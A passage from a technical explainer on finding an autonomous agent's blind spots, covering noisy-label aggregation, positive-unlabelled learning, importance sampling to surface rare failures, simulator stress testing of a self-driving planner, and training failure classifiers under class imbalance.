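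With randomly chosen states, Dawid-Skene did much better than both majority vote and no aggregation, whether the overseer was strict or lenient. With demonstrations, all the scores were lower, but Dawid-Skene still did much better than no aggregation under both overseers. It also did better than majority vote under the strict overseer, but only equalled it under the lenient one, whose demonstrations contained many harmless mismatches.

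Majority vote labelled most observations safe, because "acceptable" labels are much more common. It can detect a blind spot only if the agent usually fails there. In the worked example above, where blind spots receive 60% "unacceptable" labels, a cut-off of 50% on the estimated probability of a blind spot gives the same verdict as a majority vote for any five labels. The two methods differ when the agent fails less regularly in blind spots. If the rates of "unacceptable" labels are 30% in blind spots and 2% in safe observations, two such labels out of five imply a 90% chance of a blind spot, but a majority vote would still call the observation safe.

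*Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) reports a similar pattern in a simulation outside robotics. Each item received three, five or seven votes from simulated annotators, and Dawid-Skene recovered the true label six to seven percentage points more often than majority vote. The lead grew to between 8.7 and 10.8 points when annotators missed positives more often than they reported false ones, as a tired safety driver might. But the simulated annotators voted independently, and Dawid-Skene should do best under that condition.

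### When the two groups are not uniform

The algorithm assumes that all safe observations receive "unacceptable" labels at one rate and all blind spots at another. Demonstrations by a perfect player violated this assumption in Catcher. On the left half of the screen, where all fruit is good, the agent and the demonstrator always agreed. On the right half, they sometimes chose different but acceptable actions in safe observations. The sharpest division in the data was between observations where the two always agreed and all the rest. The algorithm split the data there, so it grouped safe observations that had harmless disagreements with the real blind spots and classified only 47.7% of observations correctly.

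The demonstrator who picked at random among acceptable actions produced mismatches on both halves of the screen, which removed this division. Accuracy rose to 92.9% with 50,000 labels, although with few labels it was lower than with the perfect demonstrator. The agent still earned less reward afterwards because of how the method set its alarm threshold. When the agent was badly trained, it always chose a worse but acceptable action in some safe observations, so every label there was a mismatch, and accuracy fell to 38.8% with a perfect demonstrator.

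The failure rate also varies between blind spots. The agent may fail on half of its visits to one and on one visit in a thousand to another, and the labels from the second would look almost exactly like those from a safe observation. *AGORA* (2026), which proposes a method for combining ratings from several language models, shows that Dawid-Skene is the wrong model when the underlying quality varies continuously instead of falling into classes. The probability of failure, p(o), varies continuously, so a developer who wants p(o) rather than a yes-or-no verdict loses information by forcing the observations into two groups.

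### Why two labels per observation are not enough

With two labels per observation, the unconstrained algorithm cannot determine its three unknowns, even from unlimited data. *Mixtures of Experts Models* (2018) explains that the data provide only the shares of observations with zero, one and two "unacceptable" labels. These shares add up to one, so they give only two independent equations for the three unknowns.

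With the worked example's values of α = 0.1, ψ_B = 0.6 and ψ_S = 0.15, 66.6% of observations receive no "unacceptable" labels, 27.8% receive one and 5.6% receive two. But α = 0.5, ψ_B = 0.33 and ψ_S = 0.06 give exactly the same shares, so we can't determine from these shares whether a tenth or half of the observations are blind spots. *Identifiability of parameters in latent structure models with many observed variables* (2008) describes the same problem in a more general setting, where a continuum of solutions fits two measurements per item, and proves that three measurements are enough under mild conditions.

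A third label can in principle distinguish the two worlds. All three labels would be "unacceptable" for 2.5% of observations in the first world and 1.8% in the second. Among 1,000 observations, that is about 25 against 18, a difference that chance could easily produce. Three labels per observation are therefore the minimum, and a reliable estimate also needs many observations or more labels on each. The constrained version for corrections has only two unknowns, so it can work with two labels.

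The algorithm also needs a way to identify which group is which, since swapping the names "blind spot" and "safe" fits the data equally well. Starting from the share of "unacceptable" labels normally identifies them correctly, as long as blind spots receive more of those labels.

### When labels repeat one another

Dawid-Skene treats each label as independent evidence. Zhang and Martinez (2025), in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, measured what happens when labels are not independent. They asked seven language models, ten times per item, whether answers to reasoning questions agreed with a reference answer, and collected 52,500 judgments under three versions of the instructions. They used human labels as the true labels.

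When asked about the same item again, the models mostly gave the same judgment. If any two labels on an item have correlation ρ, then n labels are equivalent to n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones. On the set with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, ρ was between 0.50 and 0.93, so ten judgments were equivalent to between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ones. Asking more often would barely have helped, because the equivalent number can never exceed 1/ρ.

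A two-group model that assumed independence, like the pooled version of Dawid-Skene, underestimated the judges' total error rate in all 42 combinations of model, instructions and data set. Its 95% intervals for the rate at which judges accepted wrong answers never contained the true value. Correlated labels tend to be unanimous, and the model treats unanimity as a sign of accuracy, even when the labels agree because one judge made the same mistake ten times.

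The same thing happens with consecutive camera frames. Sixty clean labels from three encounters with vans, at 20 frames each, are worth little more than three visits. The chance of a blind spot in the first example is then about 8.7%, not 0.5%. The simplest precaution is to combine the frames of each encounter into one label before running the algorithm.

Zhang and Martinez instead add the correlation to the model as a fourth unknown. This requires at least five labels per item, because with four the model can have two solutions. On the balanced set, their 95% intervals contained the true rate of wrongly accepted answers about 90% of the time. But in simulations with correlations of 0.75 and 0.90, the model still underestimated the error rate substantially, and adding more labels from the same judge did not fix this.

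They also tested whether a few verified labels would help. For judges that could barely tell right answers from wrong ones, verifying five to seven items cut the average error in the estimated share of right answers from 0.286 to 0.030, but it did not help identify which individual answers were right. The researchers chose the verified items in proportion to the true classes, which makes the result look better than it should. Right answers also made up a quarter to a half of their data. With a base rate of 0.5%, a random sample of 1,000 actions would contain only about five failures, so a developer would need a much larger sample to measure the base rate this way.

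### Recent methods for rare classes

When failures are rare, an overseer who is excellent at confirming safe actions but poor at noticing failures can still have high overall accuracy. In *A Model for Imbalanced Label Aggregation*, Singer, Gruffaz and colleagues (2026) give each annotator a separate ability for each class and give each item a difficulty. The probability of a correct label is σ(ability − difficulty), where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Dawid-Skene also allows different error rates for each class, but it treats all items in a class as equally hard.

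On 16 data sets with two classes, majority vote found an average of 73.2% of the rarer class, Dawid-Skene 81.1%, and the new model 85.9%, the same as an earlier method designed for unequal classes. The higher recall often came with more false alarms. On a product-classification data set with about seven common items for each rare one, the new model raised recall of the rare class from Dawid-Skene's 64.0% to 82.5%, but lowered the average F1 of the two classes from 0.843 to 0.707.

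These data sets are also far less imbalanced than driving data. The most imbalanced had 19 common items for every rare one, while the 100,000-action example had 199 safe actions for every failure. On the 19-to-1 set, majority vote found 80% of the rare items and Dawid-Skene found only 60%, so Dawid-Skene isn't always better at finding rare cases.

Other recent work deals with label errors during training. A common remedy for rare classes is to give their examples more weight, but Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Bounded Adjustment with Reliability-Guided Embedding for Imbalanced Learning with Noisy Labels*, warn that this also gives mislabelled examples more influence. If 69% of the failure labels are false, as in the example above, most of the extra weight goes to errors. Their method limits how much any single label can affect training. On image data sets with 20% or 40% of the labels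 replaced by wrong ones, its average error, with every class counted equally, was still 70.00%, slightly below the strongest competitor's 72.32%.

Another common technique discards examples that the model has trouble fitting, on the assumption that their labels are wrong. *Benchmarking Real-World Medical Image Classification with Noisy Labels* (2025) tested two such methods on medical images with very unequal classes. Both had higher overall accuracy than ordinary training but did worse on the rare classes. Early in training, some correctly labelled rare examples were harder to fit than mislabelled common ones, so the methods discarded them. On driving data, this technique could similarly discard correctly labelled examples of rare situations, such as those involving ambulances.

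### Treating unflagged actions as unlabelled

If an overseer doesn't correct an action, the developer can treat it as unlabelled rather than acceptable. The data then consist of known failures and a large set of unlabelled actions, some of which are also failures. Statisticians call learning from such data positive-unlabelled learning.

Elkan and Noto (2008), in *Learning Classifiers from Only Positive and Unlabeled Data*, showed that a very simple correction can be enough. The developer trains an ordinary classifier g(o) to predict whether the overseer will flag an action. If the overseer flags a fixed share c of all failures and never flags a safe action, then

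g(o) = p(o) × c, and therefore p(o) = g(o) / c.

In the 100,000-action example, large white vehicles were in view during 2,000 actions, 400 of which were failures. An overseer who catches 90% of failures flags 360 of them, so a perfect classifier gives these observations g(o) = 18%. Dividing by 0.9 recovers the true failure rate of 20%. The other 1,640 actions include 40 missed failures, so each has a 2.4% chance of being a failure. Elkan and Noto also derive this figure from g and c, and use it to retrain the classifier. Each unlabelled example enters the training data twice, here once as a failure with weight 0.024 and once as safe with weight 0.976.

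Estimating c is difficult. Elkan and Noto recommend averaging g(o) over labelled positives that the classifier did not train on. In an artificial test with 20% of the positives labelled, they estimated c as 0.193 from only 20 such examples. But their proof assumes that any example with the same features as a labelled positive is also positive. Blind spots violate this assumption because the same observation is sometimes a failure and sometimes not. The flagged large white vehicles all have g(o) = 0.18, so the procedure would estimate c at 0.18 or lower, and the corrected failure rate for those vehicles would be at least 100%.

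This answer is still correct for the original yes-or-no target, since "large white vehicle" is a blind spot. To estimate p(o), the developer has to measure c another way, for example by having a second person review complete recordings and count how many of the failures the first overseer caught.

The method also assumes that every failure is equally likely to be labelled. An overseer breaks this assumption by reacting late, which leaves the first frames of every encounter unflagged, or by missing more failures at night. *Learning from biased positive-unlabeled data via threshold calibration* addresses data in which the labelled positives are a biased sample. According to the paper, existing approaches either need an estimate of each example's labelling probability or make very restrictive assumptions about how labels arise.

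### Correcting the loss instead of the labels

A classifier learns by minimising a loss, a number that measures how far its predictions are from the labels. Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues (2013), in *Learning with Noisy Labels*, leave the wrong labels in place and change the loss so that the errors cancel out on average. Suppose the overseer misses a share m of failures and wrongly flags a share f of safe actions. Let L₁ be the loss if the true label is "unacceptable" and L₀ the loss if it is "acceptable". The corrected losses are

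for a flagged action: [(1 − f) L₁ − m L₀] / (1 − m − f)

for an unflagged action: [(1 − m) L₀ − f L₁] / (1 − m − f).

With m = 0.1 and f = 0.01, a flagged action counts as 1.112 failures and −0.112 safe actions. An unflagged one counts as 1.011 safe actions and −0.011 failures. The failure weights of the 1,445 flagged and 98,555 unflagged actions add up to 500, the true number of failures, without anyone having to work out which labels were wrong.

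That total is the difference between two much larger numbers, about 1,607 and 1,107, so it is very sensitive to the assumed error rates. If the developer assumed f was 0.5% instead of 1%, the weights would imply 1,056 failures, and at 1.5% they would imply a negative number. In their theory, Natarajan and colleagues assume the error rates are known, and in their experiments they tune them on held-out data. There, their methods reached over 88% accuracy on an artificial data set with 40% of the labels corrupted. Tuning would have to be far more precise when failures make up 0.5% of the data.

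They also propose a simpler method that weights "unacceptable" and "acceptable" labels differently. It aims for the classifier that makes the fewest mistakes overall, which is the wrong goal for a rare failure. If no observation has a failure rate above 50%, that classifier never raises an alarm.

*Learning from Noisy Labels with No Change to the Training Process* describes a later alternative, the "forward" method of Patrini and colleagues (2017). It converts the classifier's predicted failure rate p into a predicted flag rate, here 0.9p + 0.01(1 − p), and compares that with the labels. This avoids negative weights but still needs the error rates. All these corrections assume that the chance of a wrong label depends only on the true class. Action mismatches violate this assumption because they are most common when several actions are acceptable.

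### Separating missing features from careless execution

An accurate "unacceptable" label shows that the agent failed, but not whether it failed because of a missing feature or a badly executed action. Ramakrishnan, Unhelkar and colleagues (2021), in *A Bayesian Approach to Identifying Representational Errors*, developed the Generative Error Model to distinguish these causes. They use "blind spot" to mean a feature the agent cannot observe, rather than an observation on which it can fail.

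The model describes how errors arise. The agent cannot see some features of the true state and acts as though they had particular values, for instance as though every large white vehicle were a van. It takes the best action for that imagined state, except that with some probability, called the execution noise, it acts at random. Given a record of true states, actions and errors, Bayesian inference infers which combinations of invisible features and execution noise would best explain the record. Failures that occur only around ambulances suggest a missing feature, whereas noise is the better explanation if they are scattered over all kinds of traffic.

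The first test of the model used an agent that had to collect green objects and avoid red ones but could not see colour. The agent also acted at random 10% of the time. From 100 recorded actions, the model assigned a 70% probability to the correct explanation, that the agent could see position but not colour. It overestimated the noise, most often at 40%. Estimating the noise still helped, because when the agent acted at random 30% of the time, a version of the model with noise fixed at 1% attributed the random errors to additional missing features.

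In a second test, people prepared dishes from memory in a mock kitchen where salt and sugar looked identical. About 24% of the 2,420 recorded actions were errors, and fewer than a third of those involved salt or sugar. The model had to name the exact set of ingredients, up to three out of 14, that a person could not identify. It was right about 30% of the time, compared with 0.2% for random guessing. That is impressive for such noisy data, but too unreliable to be the basis for choosing an expensive new sensor.

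The model also needs much more information than a blind-spot classifier. The observer must know the true state at every step and the best action in that state, and the missing feature must already be on the observer's list. If the recordings do not show which vehicles were ambulances, the model cannot detect that the agent cannot recognise them, and it will attribute those failures to noise or to another feature that happens to fit.

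## Finding enough failures to learn from

Even with accurate labels, a developer may have too few failures to train a classifier. At a base rate of 0.5%, an overseer has to judge about 20,000 randomly chosen actions to find 100 failures. Driving would take more, because failures come in bursts and many of those 100 could be from the same encounter. If there are 25 ambulance encounters in every 100,000 actions, it would take about 400,000 actions to get 100 separate encounters.

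### What a clean record rules out

An overseer may also judge hundreds of actions without finding any failure. If the true failure rate is p, then n independent actions are all acceptable with probability (1 − p)^n. Setting this probability to 5% gives the upper limit on the failure rate at 95% confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n.

Statisticians call the approximation the rule of three. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) describes similar bounds in medicine, where a trial without complications does not prove that a treatment has none. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, gives exact figures: 29 trials without a failure put the rate below 10%, 299 below 1%, and 2,995 below 0.1%. A developer who sees no failures in 200 judgements therefore cannot rule out a rate of 1.5%, three times the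 base rate in the example.

Even at a rate of 0.1% per action, a drive of 1,000 independent actions includes at least one failure 63% of the time.

The number of deployment attempts that a clean test record covers also depends on whether the agent keeps its progress after a failure. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) considers tests of whether an AI agent can complete a dangerous task with several steps. Suppose the agent attempts each of four steps ten times and never succeeds. If any failed step sends it back to the beginning, this record shows with 97.5% confidence that it has at most a 1% chance of finishing the task within 169 attempts at individual steps. If it keeps its progress, the same bound holds for only ten attempts. Both results assume that the agent is no more likely to succeed at a step in deployment than in the tests, which the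 tests cannot check.

### Labelling the riskiest cases first

A screening model can reduce the overseer's labeling work by picking out actions that are more likely to be failures. Suppose the developer uses a crude rule, "large vehicle ahead", which applies to 8,000 of the 100,000 actions. These include 400 of the 500 failures, so the failure rate among them is 5%. The overseer would need to label about 2,000 actions instead of 20,000 to find 100 failures.

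The developer should also label some of the remaining actions, because the rule misses 100 failures. The table shows the expected result of labelling a quarter of the first group and 1% of the second.

| | Actions | Failures | Labelled | Failures found | Weight of each label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large vehicle ahead | 8,000 | 400 | 2,000 | 100 | 4 |
| No large vehicle ahead | 92,000 | 100 | 920 | 1 | 100 |

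Failures make up 3.5% of these labels, seven times the true rate. To correct for this, the developer weights each label by the inverse of its chance of selection, so a label from the first group counts as four actions and a label from the second counts as 100. The weighted number of failures is 100 × 4 + 1 × 100 = 500, which gives the correct rate of 0.5%.

Screening helps much more with finding failures than with measuring how common they are. With 2,920 random labels, the overseer would find about 15 failures, compared with 101 with screening. But screening only reduces the typical error in the estimated total from about 131 failures to 107. Most of the remaining error comes from the second group, where each failure found adds 100 to the estimate.

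Whether the classifier needs the weights depends on how the developer selected the cases. If the screening rule uses only information in the agent's observation o, it does not change the failure probability p(o). A sufficiently flexible classifier can then learn p(o) without weights, although the developer still needs them to estimate the base rate or the precision of the alarms. But if the rule uses a microphone that the agent lacks to pick up sirens, ambulances will make up a much larger share of the selected large white vehicles than of those on the road. Without weights, the classifier would overestimate the risk for every large white vehicle.

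Reweighting cannot correct for actions that had no chance of being selected for labelling, so part of the labelling budget should always go to randomly chosen actions, including ones the screening model classifies as safe.

### Learning from weaker versions of the agent

A good screening model has to learn from failures, but the developer has few of them. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) got around this in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* by training a failure predictor on earlier, weaker versions of the agent, which failed much more often.

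The experiments used two kinds of simulated agent: one drove a racing car and failed if it hit a wall, and the other controlled a humanoid body and failed if it fell. Each episode, or complete run, began from a randomly chosen track shape or body pose. Among five humanoid agents, the median agent failed once in 110,000 episodes. Random testing would have needed more than 300,000 episodes for a 95% chance of finding at least one failure, which is more episodes than the agent's training took.

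The predictor f(x, θ) estimates the probability of failure from the starting condition x and a description θ of the agent. The description includes how far training had progressed and, for agents that explored by acting partly at random, how much randomness they used. Uesato and colleagues trained the predictor on records from the agent's own training, leaving out the earliest stage, when the agent failed very often.

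To find a failure, they drew 1,000 random tracks or 10,000 random poses, ran the agent only from the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeated this until the agent failed. Predicting the risk of a track or pose takes much less computation than running the agent from it.

| | Driving | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|
| Median episodes to find a failure, random testing | 1,000 | 110,000 |
| Median episodes to find a failure, with predictor | 5 | 33 |
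| Episodes to estimate the failure rate, random testing | 11,000 | 510,000 |
| Episodes to estimate the failure rate, with predictor | 750 | 15,000 |

For the humanoid, the search took about six minutes, plus 70 minutes to train the predictor, instead of 77 hours. A simpler method, which reran the starting conditions that had caused failures in training, needed a median of 10,000 episodes. It found no failures for one of the humanoid agents, because that agent had learned to handle those conditions but still failed under others.

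The last two rows of the table are for estimates that fall within a factor of three of the true failure rate with 95% confidence. The researchers made these estimates with importance sampling, which corrects for uneven selection in the same way as the weights in the previous example. They drew starting conditions at random and kept each one with probability √f(x). They then counted each failure as 1/√f(x), averaged over all the kept conditions, and multiplied the result by the mean of √f(x) over random starting conditions.

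For example, a condition with a predicted risk of 4% has a one-in-five chance of selection, so a failure there counts five times. With a predicted risk of 0.01%, the chance is one in 100 and a failure counts 100 times. If the researchers had selected in proportion to f(x) itself, that second failure would have counted 10,000 times and could have dominated the estimate. They prove that selecting in proportion to the square root of f(x) gives the smallest variance if f is accurate.

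The estimate is correct on average even with a poor predictor, as long as every condition that can lead to failure has some chance of being selected. With a limited number of runs, though, a predictor that underrates one type of failure will often make the estimate too low. Uesato and colleagues suggest running random tests in parallel and using their result if they find several failures. This at most doubles the number of runs. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) proposes an importance-sampling estimator with error guarantees for a finite number of samples.

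### When weaker agents are a good guide

To explain why the method works, Uesato and colleagues consider a simplified case in which the probability of failure has two separate factors:

f(x, θ) = g(x) × h(θ).

Here g(x) measures how difficult the starting condition is, and h(θ) measures how fragile the agent is. If an early humanoid fails in 1% of episodes, 10,000 episodes produce 100 failures to learn g from. The final humanoid would need 11 million episodes to produce as many. Its h remains hard to estimate, but the search works without it. For a given agent, h multiplies every prediction by the same number, which doesn't change which condition is riskiest and cancels out of the importance-sampling estimate.

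The method does not work if the final agent fails in different situations from its earlier versions. Suppose early versions of the humanoid fall mostly from crouching poses, while the final version falls only from twisted ones. The predictor would keep selecting crouching poses. Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that their approach is not enough if the final agent's failures look nothing like the earlier ones.

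Weaker agents also help less with blind spots like the ambulance, because those failures are no more common in early versions than in the final one. Early versions fail in other ways, such as steering poorly, which could draw the search away from ambulances. If every version ran only in a simulator without ambulances, the records would not contain the failure.

The simulators in these experiments supplied the labels by automatically detecting every crash and fall. The predictors learned from the last 150,000 driving episodes and 200,000 humanoid episodes of training, far more than a human overseer could judge. A developer who relies on human labels could instead compute what several versions of the agent would have done in recorded situations and ask the overseer to judge a selection of those actions.

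### Testing the version that will be deployed

Failures from training can be misleading even when they come from nearly the same agent. *BlinkMimic* (Chen, 2026) trained a simulated humanoid robot to imitate 40 recorded motion clips. Late in training, the robot still failed at particular moments in a few clips. Where it failed most often in training was a poor guide to what it should practise, because the training policy acted with added noise in a simulator with randomly varied physics, while the deployed policy was an average of recent versions and ran without either. Some moments were too difficult only under training conditions and kept getting extra practice, while others caused failures only in the deployed policy and got none.

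Chen therefore measured the deployed policy's failures separately. After the first 1,000 training iterations, a second simulator ran this policy through the whole library every 125 iterations, without noise or varied physics. Each run began 4 to 9 seconds before the section being tested, so the robot reached that section with errors it had built up by itself. Chen recorded the first failure of each run and spread it over the second in which it occurred and the ten seconds before, because the mistake usually began earlier. These results determined where 15% of practice episodes started, and older results gradually lost influence.

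In an earlier version of the system, three training runs had 23, 22 and 10 late failures without the tests and 2, 10 and 2 with them. In the released version, the total fell from 18 to 9, but the individual runs overlapped, with 10, 0 and 8 failures without the tests and 1, 8 and 0 with them, so three runs do not establish an effect there. All the tests took place in simulation, and "deployment conditions" meant the simulator's evaluation settings, which leave out any real road conditions the simulator lacks.

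A developer can combine this with Uesato and colleagues' method by using weaker agents to decide where to look, then collecting the final labels on the current agent's actions. Judgements of an old version's actions are not reliable labels for a new version that would act differently.

He, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model*, also use the current agent's failures to guide the search. They train a risk model on these failures, use it to choose scenarios for further training, and in some tasks repeat the process after each update. One simulated robot, a four-legged walker, started with a failure rate of 3.58 in 10,000. At that rate, finding 100 failures would take about 280,000 random runs. Six rounds of this process reduced the rate to 1.47 in 10,000, but the reduction can't all be attributed to the search,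 because much of it came from adjusting when the robot switched between its original policy and the newly trained one.

He and colleagues use the risk model's output as a ranking score, not a calibrated probability. They mix risk-based selection with some uniform selection so that every candidate scenario could be selected. On a physical robot arm picking up a banana, the estimated failure rate fell from 11.15% to 3.72%, but the estimates came from 50 weighted trials with an effective sample size of only 12.44. Effective sample size is the square of the total weight divided by the sum of the squared weights, and it falls when a few trials carry most of the weight.

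A separate experiment by He and colleagues shows that the variety of failures matters as well as their number. They trained the same small classifier on two data sets, each with ten examples from unusual regions and 100 from ordinary ones. The unusual examples came from a single region in the first set and from ten regions in the second. On the nine regions missing from the first set, accuracy was 45.4% with the first set and 77.2% with the second. But the second set covered fewer ordinary regions, and accuracy on ordinary cases was 70.8% with it, compared with 92.4% with the first. A developer who puts all their effort into collecting failures can therefore end up with a classifier that raises false alarms in ordinary cases.

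### Searching for collisions in a driving simulator

Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, searched for rare failures in a commercial self-driving truck's planning software. In their simulation, another vehicle cut in front of the truck while random errors distorted the truck's estimate of that vehicle's position. A simple driver model collided in 40.1% of random tests, while the commercial planner had no collisions in 2,000 random tests. By the rule of three, the planner's collision rate is below about 0.15% for this scenario and these errors.

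The researchers then tried two methods that choose the position errors deliberately. Adaptive stress testing trains a second agent to cause collisions, rewarding it for using likely errors and penalizing it more the farther apart the vehicles pass. Diffusion-based failure sampling trains a generative model to produce sequences of errors, keeps the most dangerous 30%, and trains the model again on those. Both methods learn from near misses, whereas the predictor in Uesato and colleagues' experiments learned only from whether a run had failed.

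Adaptive stress testing caused a collision in 94.6% of 300 runs, and diffusion-based sampling in 3.1%. The collisions from adaptive stress testing tended to follow a single pattern and required much less likely position errors. Diffusion-based sampling found only nine collisions, but they were more varied and more plausible. In four of the nine, the truck would at some point have needed to brake harder than it physically could to avoid the collision. Warner and colleagues attribute the other five to the planner.

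A blind-spot classifier may learn little more from a few hundred near-identical collisions than from one. The developer should group similar collisions before counting them and give less weight to the less likely ones. This kind of search also explores only the disturbances the developer put into the simulator. For example, varying a vehicle's apparent position can reveal that the planner brakes too late, but not that the software cannot recognise ambulances.

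### Searching groups of similar cases

A developer who has recordings but no suitable simulator can group the recorded cases and look for groups with many failures. *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World* (Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues, 2016) introduced this method for image and text classifiers. One classifier in the paper had learned from pictures of black dogs and non-black cats, so it could confidently label a white dog as a cat.

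The method first groups confident predictions by their features and confidence scores, and gives each group a short description. It then uses a bandit algorithm, named after a gambler choosing between slot machines, to decide which group to label from next. The algorithm labels one case from every group and afterwards picks the group with the highest value of

m + √(2 ln N / n),

where m is the average reward from the group, n is the number of labels from it, and N is the total number of labels. The reward is 1 for finding an error, minus the cost of the label. The second term favours groups that the overseer has hardly examined.

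Suppose labels are free and group A has 2 errors in 10 labels, group B has 0 in 3, and group C has 1 in 20. Their scores are 1.04, 1.53 and 0.64, so the next label goes to group B, even though it has no errors so far. Lakkaraju and colleagues also give older results less weight as a group runs out of unlabelled cases.

The algorithm could label 20% of the confident predictions. On 25,000 cat and dog images, half of them held back for testing, it came closer to the best possible choice of groups than did random selection, selecting the least confident predictions, or two methods that looked for outliers. It often chose groups of white chihuahuas and brown dogs, which were missing from the training data, and chose white cats less often.

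This worked because errors were concentrated in recognisable groups. With rarer failures, the formula would explore for a very long time. After 10,000 labels in total, the exploration term is still 0.05 for a group with about 7,400 of them, which is larger than the 0.045 difference between failure rates of 5% and 0.5%. A developer would need a smaller exploration term or an initial screening step.

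Ramakrishnan and colleagues give three reasons the method does not transfer directly to agents. An agent's states come in sequences that depend on who is acting, several actions may be acceptable in the same state, and some mistakes are too dangerous to make to obtain a label. Grouping recorded observations and having the overseer judge the agent's intended actions would avoid the danger but miss situations that never appear in the recordings.

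Finding the right groups is also difficult. In *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models*, Plumb, Johnson and colleagues (2022) trained image classifiers to fail on particular kinds of pictures and tested four methods for discovering these failures. The best method found 88% of the planted blind spots in artificial images but only 48% in real photographs, even though the researchers used a more lenient standard for success there. Another method's rate fell from 79% to 14%. All four did worse when a classifier had several blind spots, and most did worse on narrowly defined ones. These methods started with labels for every image, which an overseer with a limited budget could not provide.

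### Carrying a correction forward

After an overseer takes over, the correction data don't show where the agent would have gone, so Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2020) predicted it. They used the recorded data to fit a transition model, which estimates the probability of each possible next observation given the current observation and action. Starting from each correction, they used this model to simulate the agent's policy for a few steps and labelled the predicted observations as unacceptable.

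In Catcher, an agent that used the resulting classifier to decide when to ask for help earned about as much reward as one with a classifier trained on uninterrupted, and therefore unsafe, runs. In Flappy Bird, the extra labels also brought the reward closer to that of an agent that always asked for help.

In the ambulance example, the safety driver takes over at the eleventh of 20 camera frames. Also labeling the remaining nine frames as failures would add 225 failure labels across the 25 encounters. The classifier would then have examples of the car already blocking the ambulance, but no additional encounters to learn from.

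Some of the added labels may be wrong. The car might have pulled over one frame later, or the transition model might predict a situation that would never have occurred. The classifier would then raise alarms in safe situations. Ramakrishnan and colleagues accept a small number of false alarms to get a more cautious agent, and suggest that the labels could become weaker with each step.

The games also made the prediction unusually easy. Good and bad fruit fall the same way, so recordings of the paddle approaching good fruit show what would happen with bad fruit. Ambulances, however, drive differently from delivery vans, and the recordings would contain few examples of what ambulances do when a car fails to make way. Ramakrishnan and colleagues expect transition models to be harder to estimate from complex observations such as camera images, and propose using a simplified description of the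 scene instead.

### Adding corrections to demonstrations

Demonstrations miss more of the agent's failures, and Ramakrishnan and colleagues tested whether a limited period of supervision could make up for this. They started with 250 demonstration labels in Catcher and 1,000 in Flappy Bird, then added increasing numbers of corrections.

In Catcher, the corrections considerably improved the F1 score on observations in the data, and the agent earned more reward when it used the classifier to ask for help. Reward also improved in Flappy Bird. At least in Catcher, the researchers also carried the added corrections forward, so we can't tell from the reward results how much the corrections alone would have helped.

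This approach lets a developer use existing recordings of human driving and add supervised sessions only for situations the recordings rarely cover. But those sessions still put an unreliable agent in control, so they should begin on a closed track or at low speed.

Combining the two sources also makes it harder to estimate the true labels, because only the demonstrations contain action mismatch noise. If the developer estimates one error rate for all the labels, the algorithm will give the demonstrations too much weight and the corrections too little. The original Dawid-Skene algorithm lets the developer avoid this by treating demonstrations and corrections as separate observers.

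## Training the classifier when failures are rare

Even after correcting the labels and searching for failures, a developer usually has far more safe examples than unacceptable ones. A classifier trained on this data may label every example safe. Most remedies either change the mix of training examples or lower the threshold for an alarm, and researchers disagree about whether changing the mix helps.

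### Why a classifier answers "safe" everywhere

Most classification software labels a case positive when its predicted probability is above 50%. In the 100,000-action example, even the riskiest observation, a large white vehicle, leads to failure only 20% of the time, so a classifier that has learned the risks perfectly will never predict a failure at that threshold.

Xia and Klusowski (2026), in *Classification Imbalance as Transfer Learning*, calculate the size of this effect in a simple case. Suppose the classifier gets one number for each action. For safe actions this number follows a bell curve, and for failures it follows another bell curve of the same width, with its centre d standard deviations away. If there are r safe actions for every failure, even the best possible classifier misses this share of the failures at a threshold of 50%:

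Φ(−d/2 + ln(r)/d),

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. With d = 2, the classifier misses 16% of failures when the classes are equally common. With 199 safe actions for every failure, it misses 95%.

*The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models* (van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues, 2022) reports results from simulated medical data. When 1% of the patients had the outcome of interest, models trained on the unaltered data had a median recall of 0% at a threshold of 50%.

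A lower threshold is enough to fix this if the classifier has learned the risks correctly, but with so few failures to learn from, it may not have. With only 25 ambulance encounters, a flexible model can memorise details such as the weather on those days and then fail to recognise the next ambulance. *A statistical theory of overfitting for imbalanced classification* (2025) reports simulations in which such memorisation, called overfitting, harmed the rare class more than the common one.

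Rarity doesn't always have these effects. In *When Single-Dataset Conclusions Fail*, Musayev (2026) trained a random forest, which combines many decision trees, on 284,807 credit-card transactions, 492 of them fraudulent. It reached an F1 score of 0.861 on held-out data with a 50% threshold and no adjustment for rarity. The features in that data set separate most frauds from ordinary purchases. In a blind spot, though, the available features cannot fully separate failures from safe actions, so the predicted probabilities will often stay low.

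### Changing the training data or the threshold

Random undersampling discards safe examples until the two classes are the same size. In the 100,000-action example, the developer would keep all 500 failures and only 500 of the 99,500 safe actions. Training becomes faster, but the classifier loses most of its evidence about safe cases that resemble failures. Only about eight of the 1,600 safe actions around large white vehicles would remain, compared with 400 failures. About one time in ten, four or fewer would remain, and the estimated risk for those vehicles would be at least 33% instead of 20%, even after the correction for rebalancing described below.

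Random oversampling draws failures repeatedly until the training set has as many failures as safe actions. Each failure then appears 199 times on average. The developer loses no data, but the copies add no new examples of ambulances, and a flexible model can memorise them.

SMOTE (Synthetic Minority Over-sampling Technique) creates artificial failures instead of copying real ones. It takes a real failure, finds its nearest neighbours among the other failures (usually five), and places a new example at a random point on the line between it and one of them. Suppose one failure involved a 6-metre vehicle at a distance of 40 metres, and a neighbouring failure involved an 8-metre vehicle at 20 metres. A point a quarter of the way from the first to the second describes a 6.5-metre vehicle at 35 metres, which is plausible. But if the two failures were a missed ambulance and a missed traffic cone,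 a point halfway between them would not correspond to any real object.

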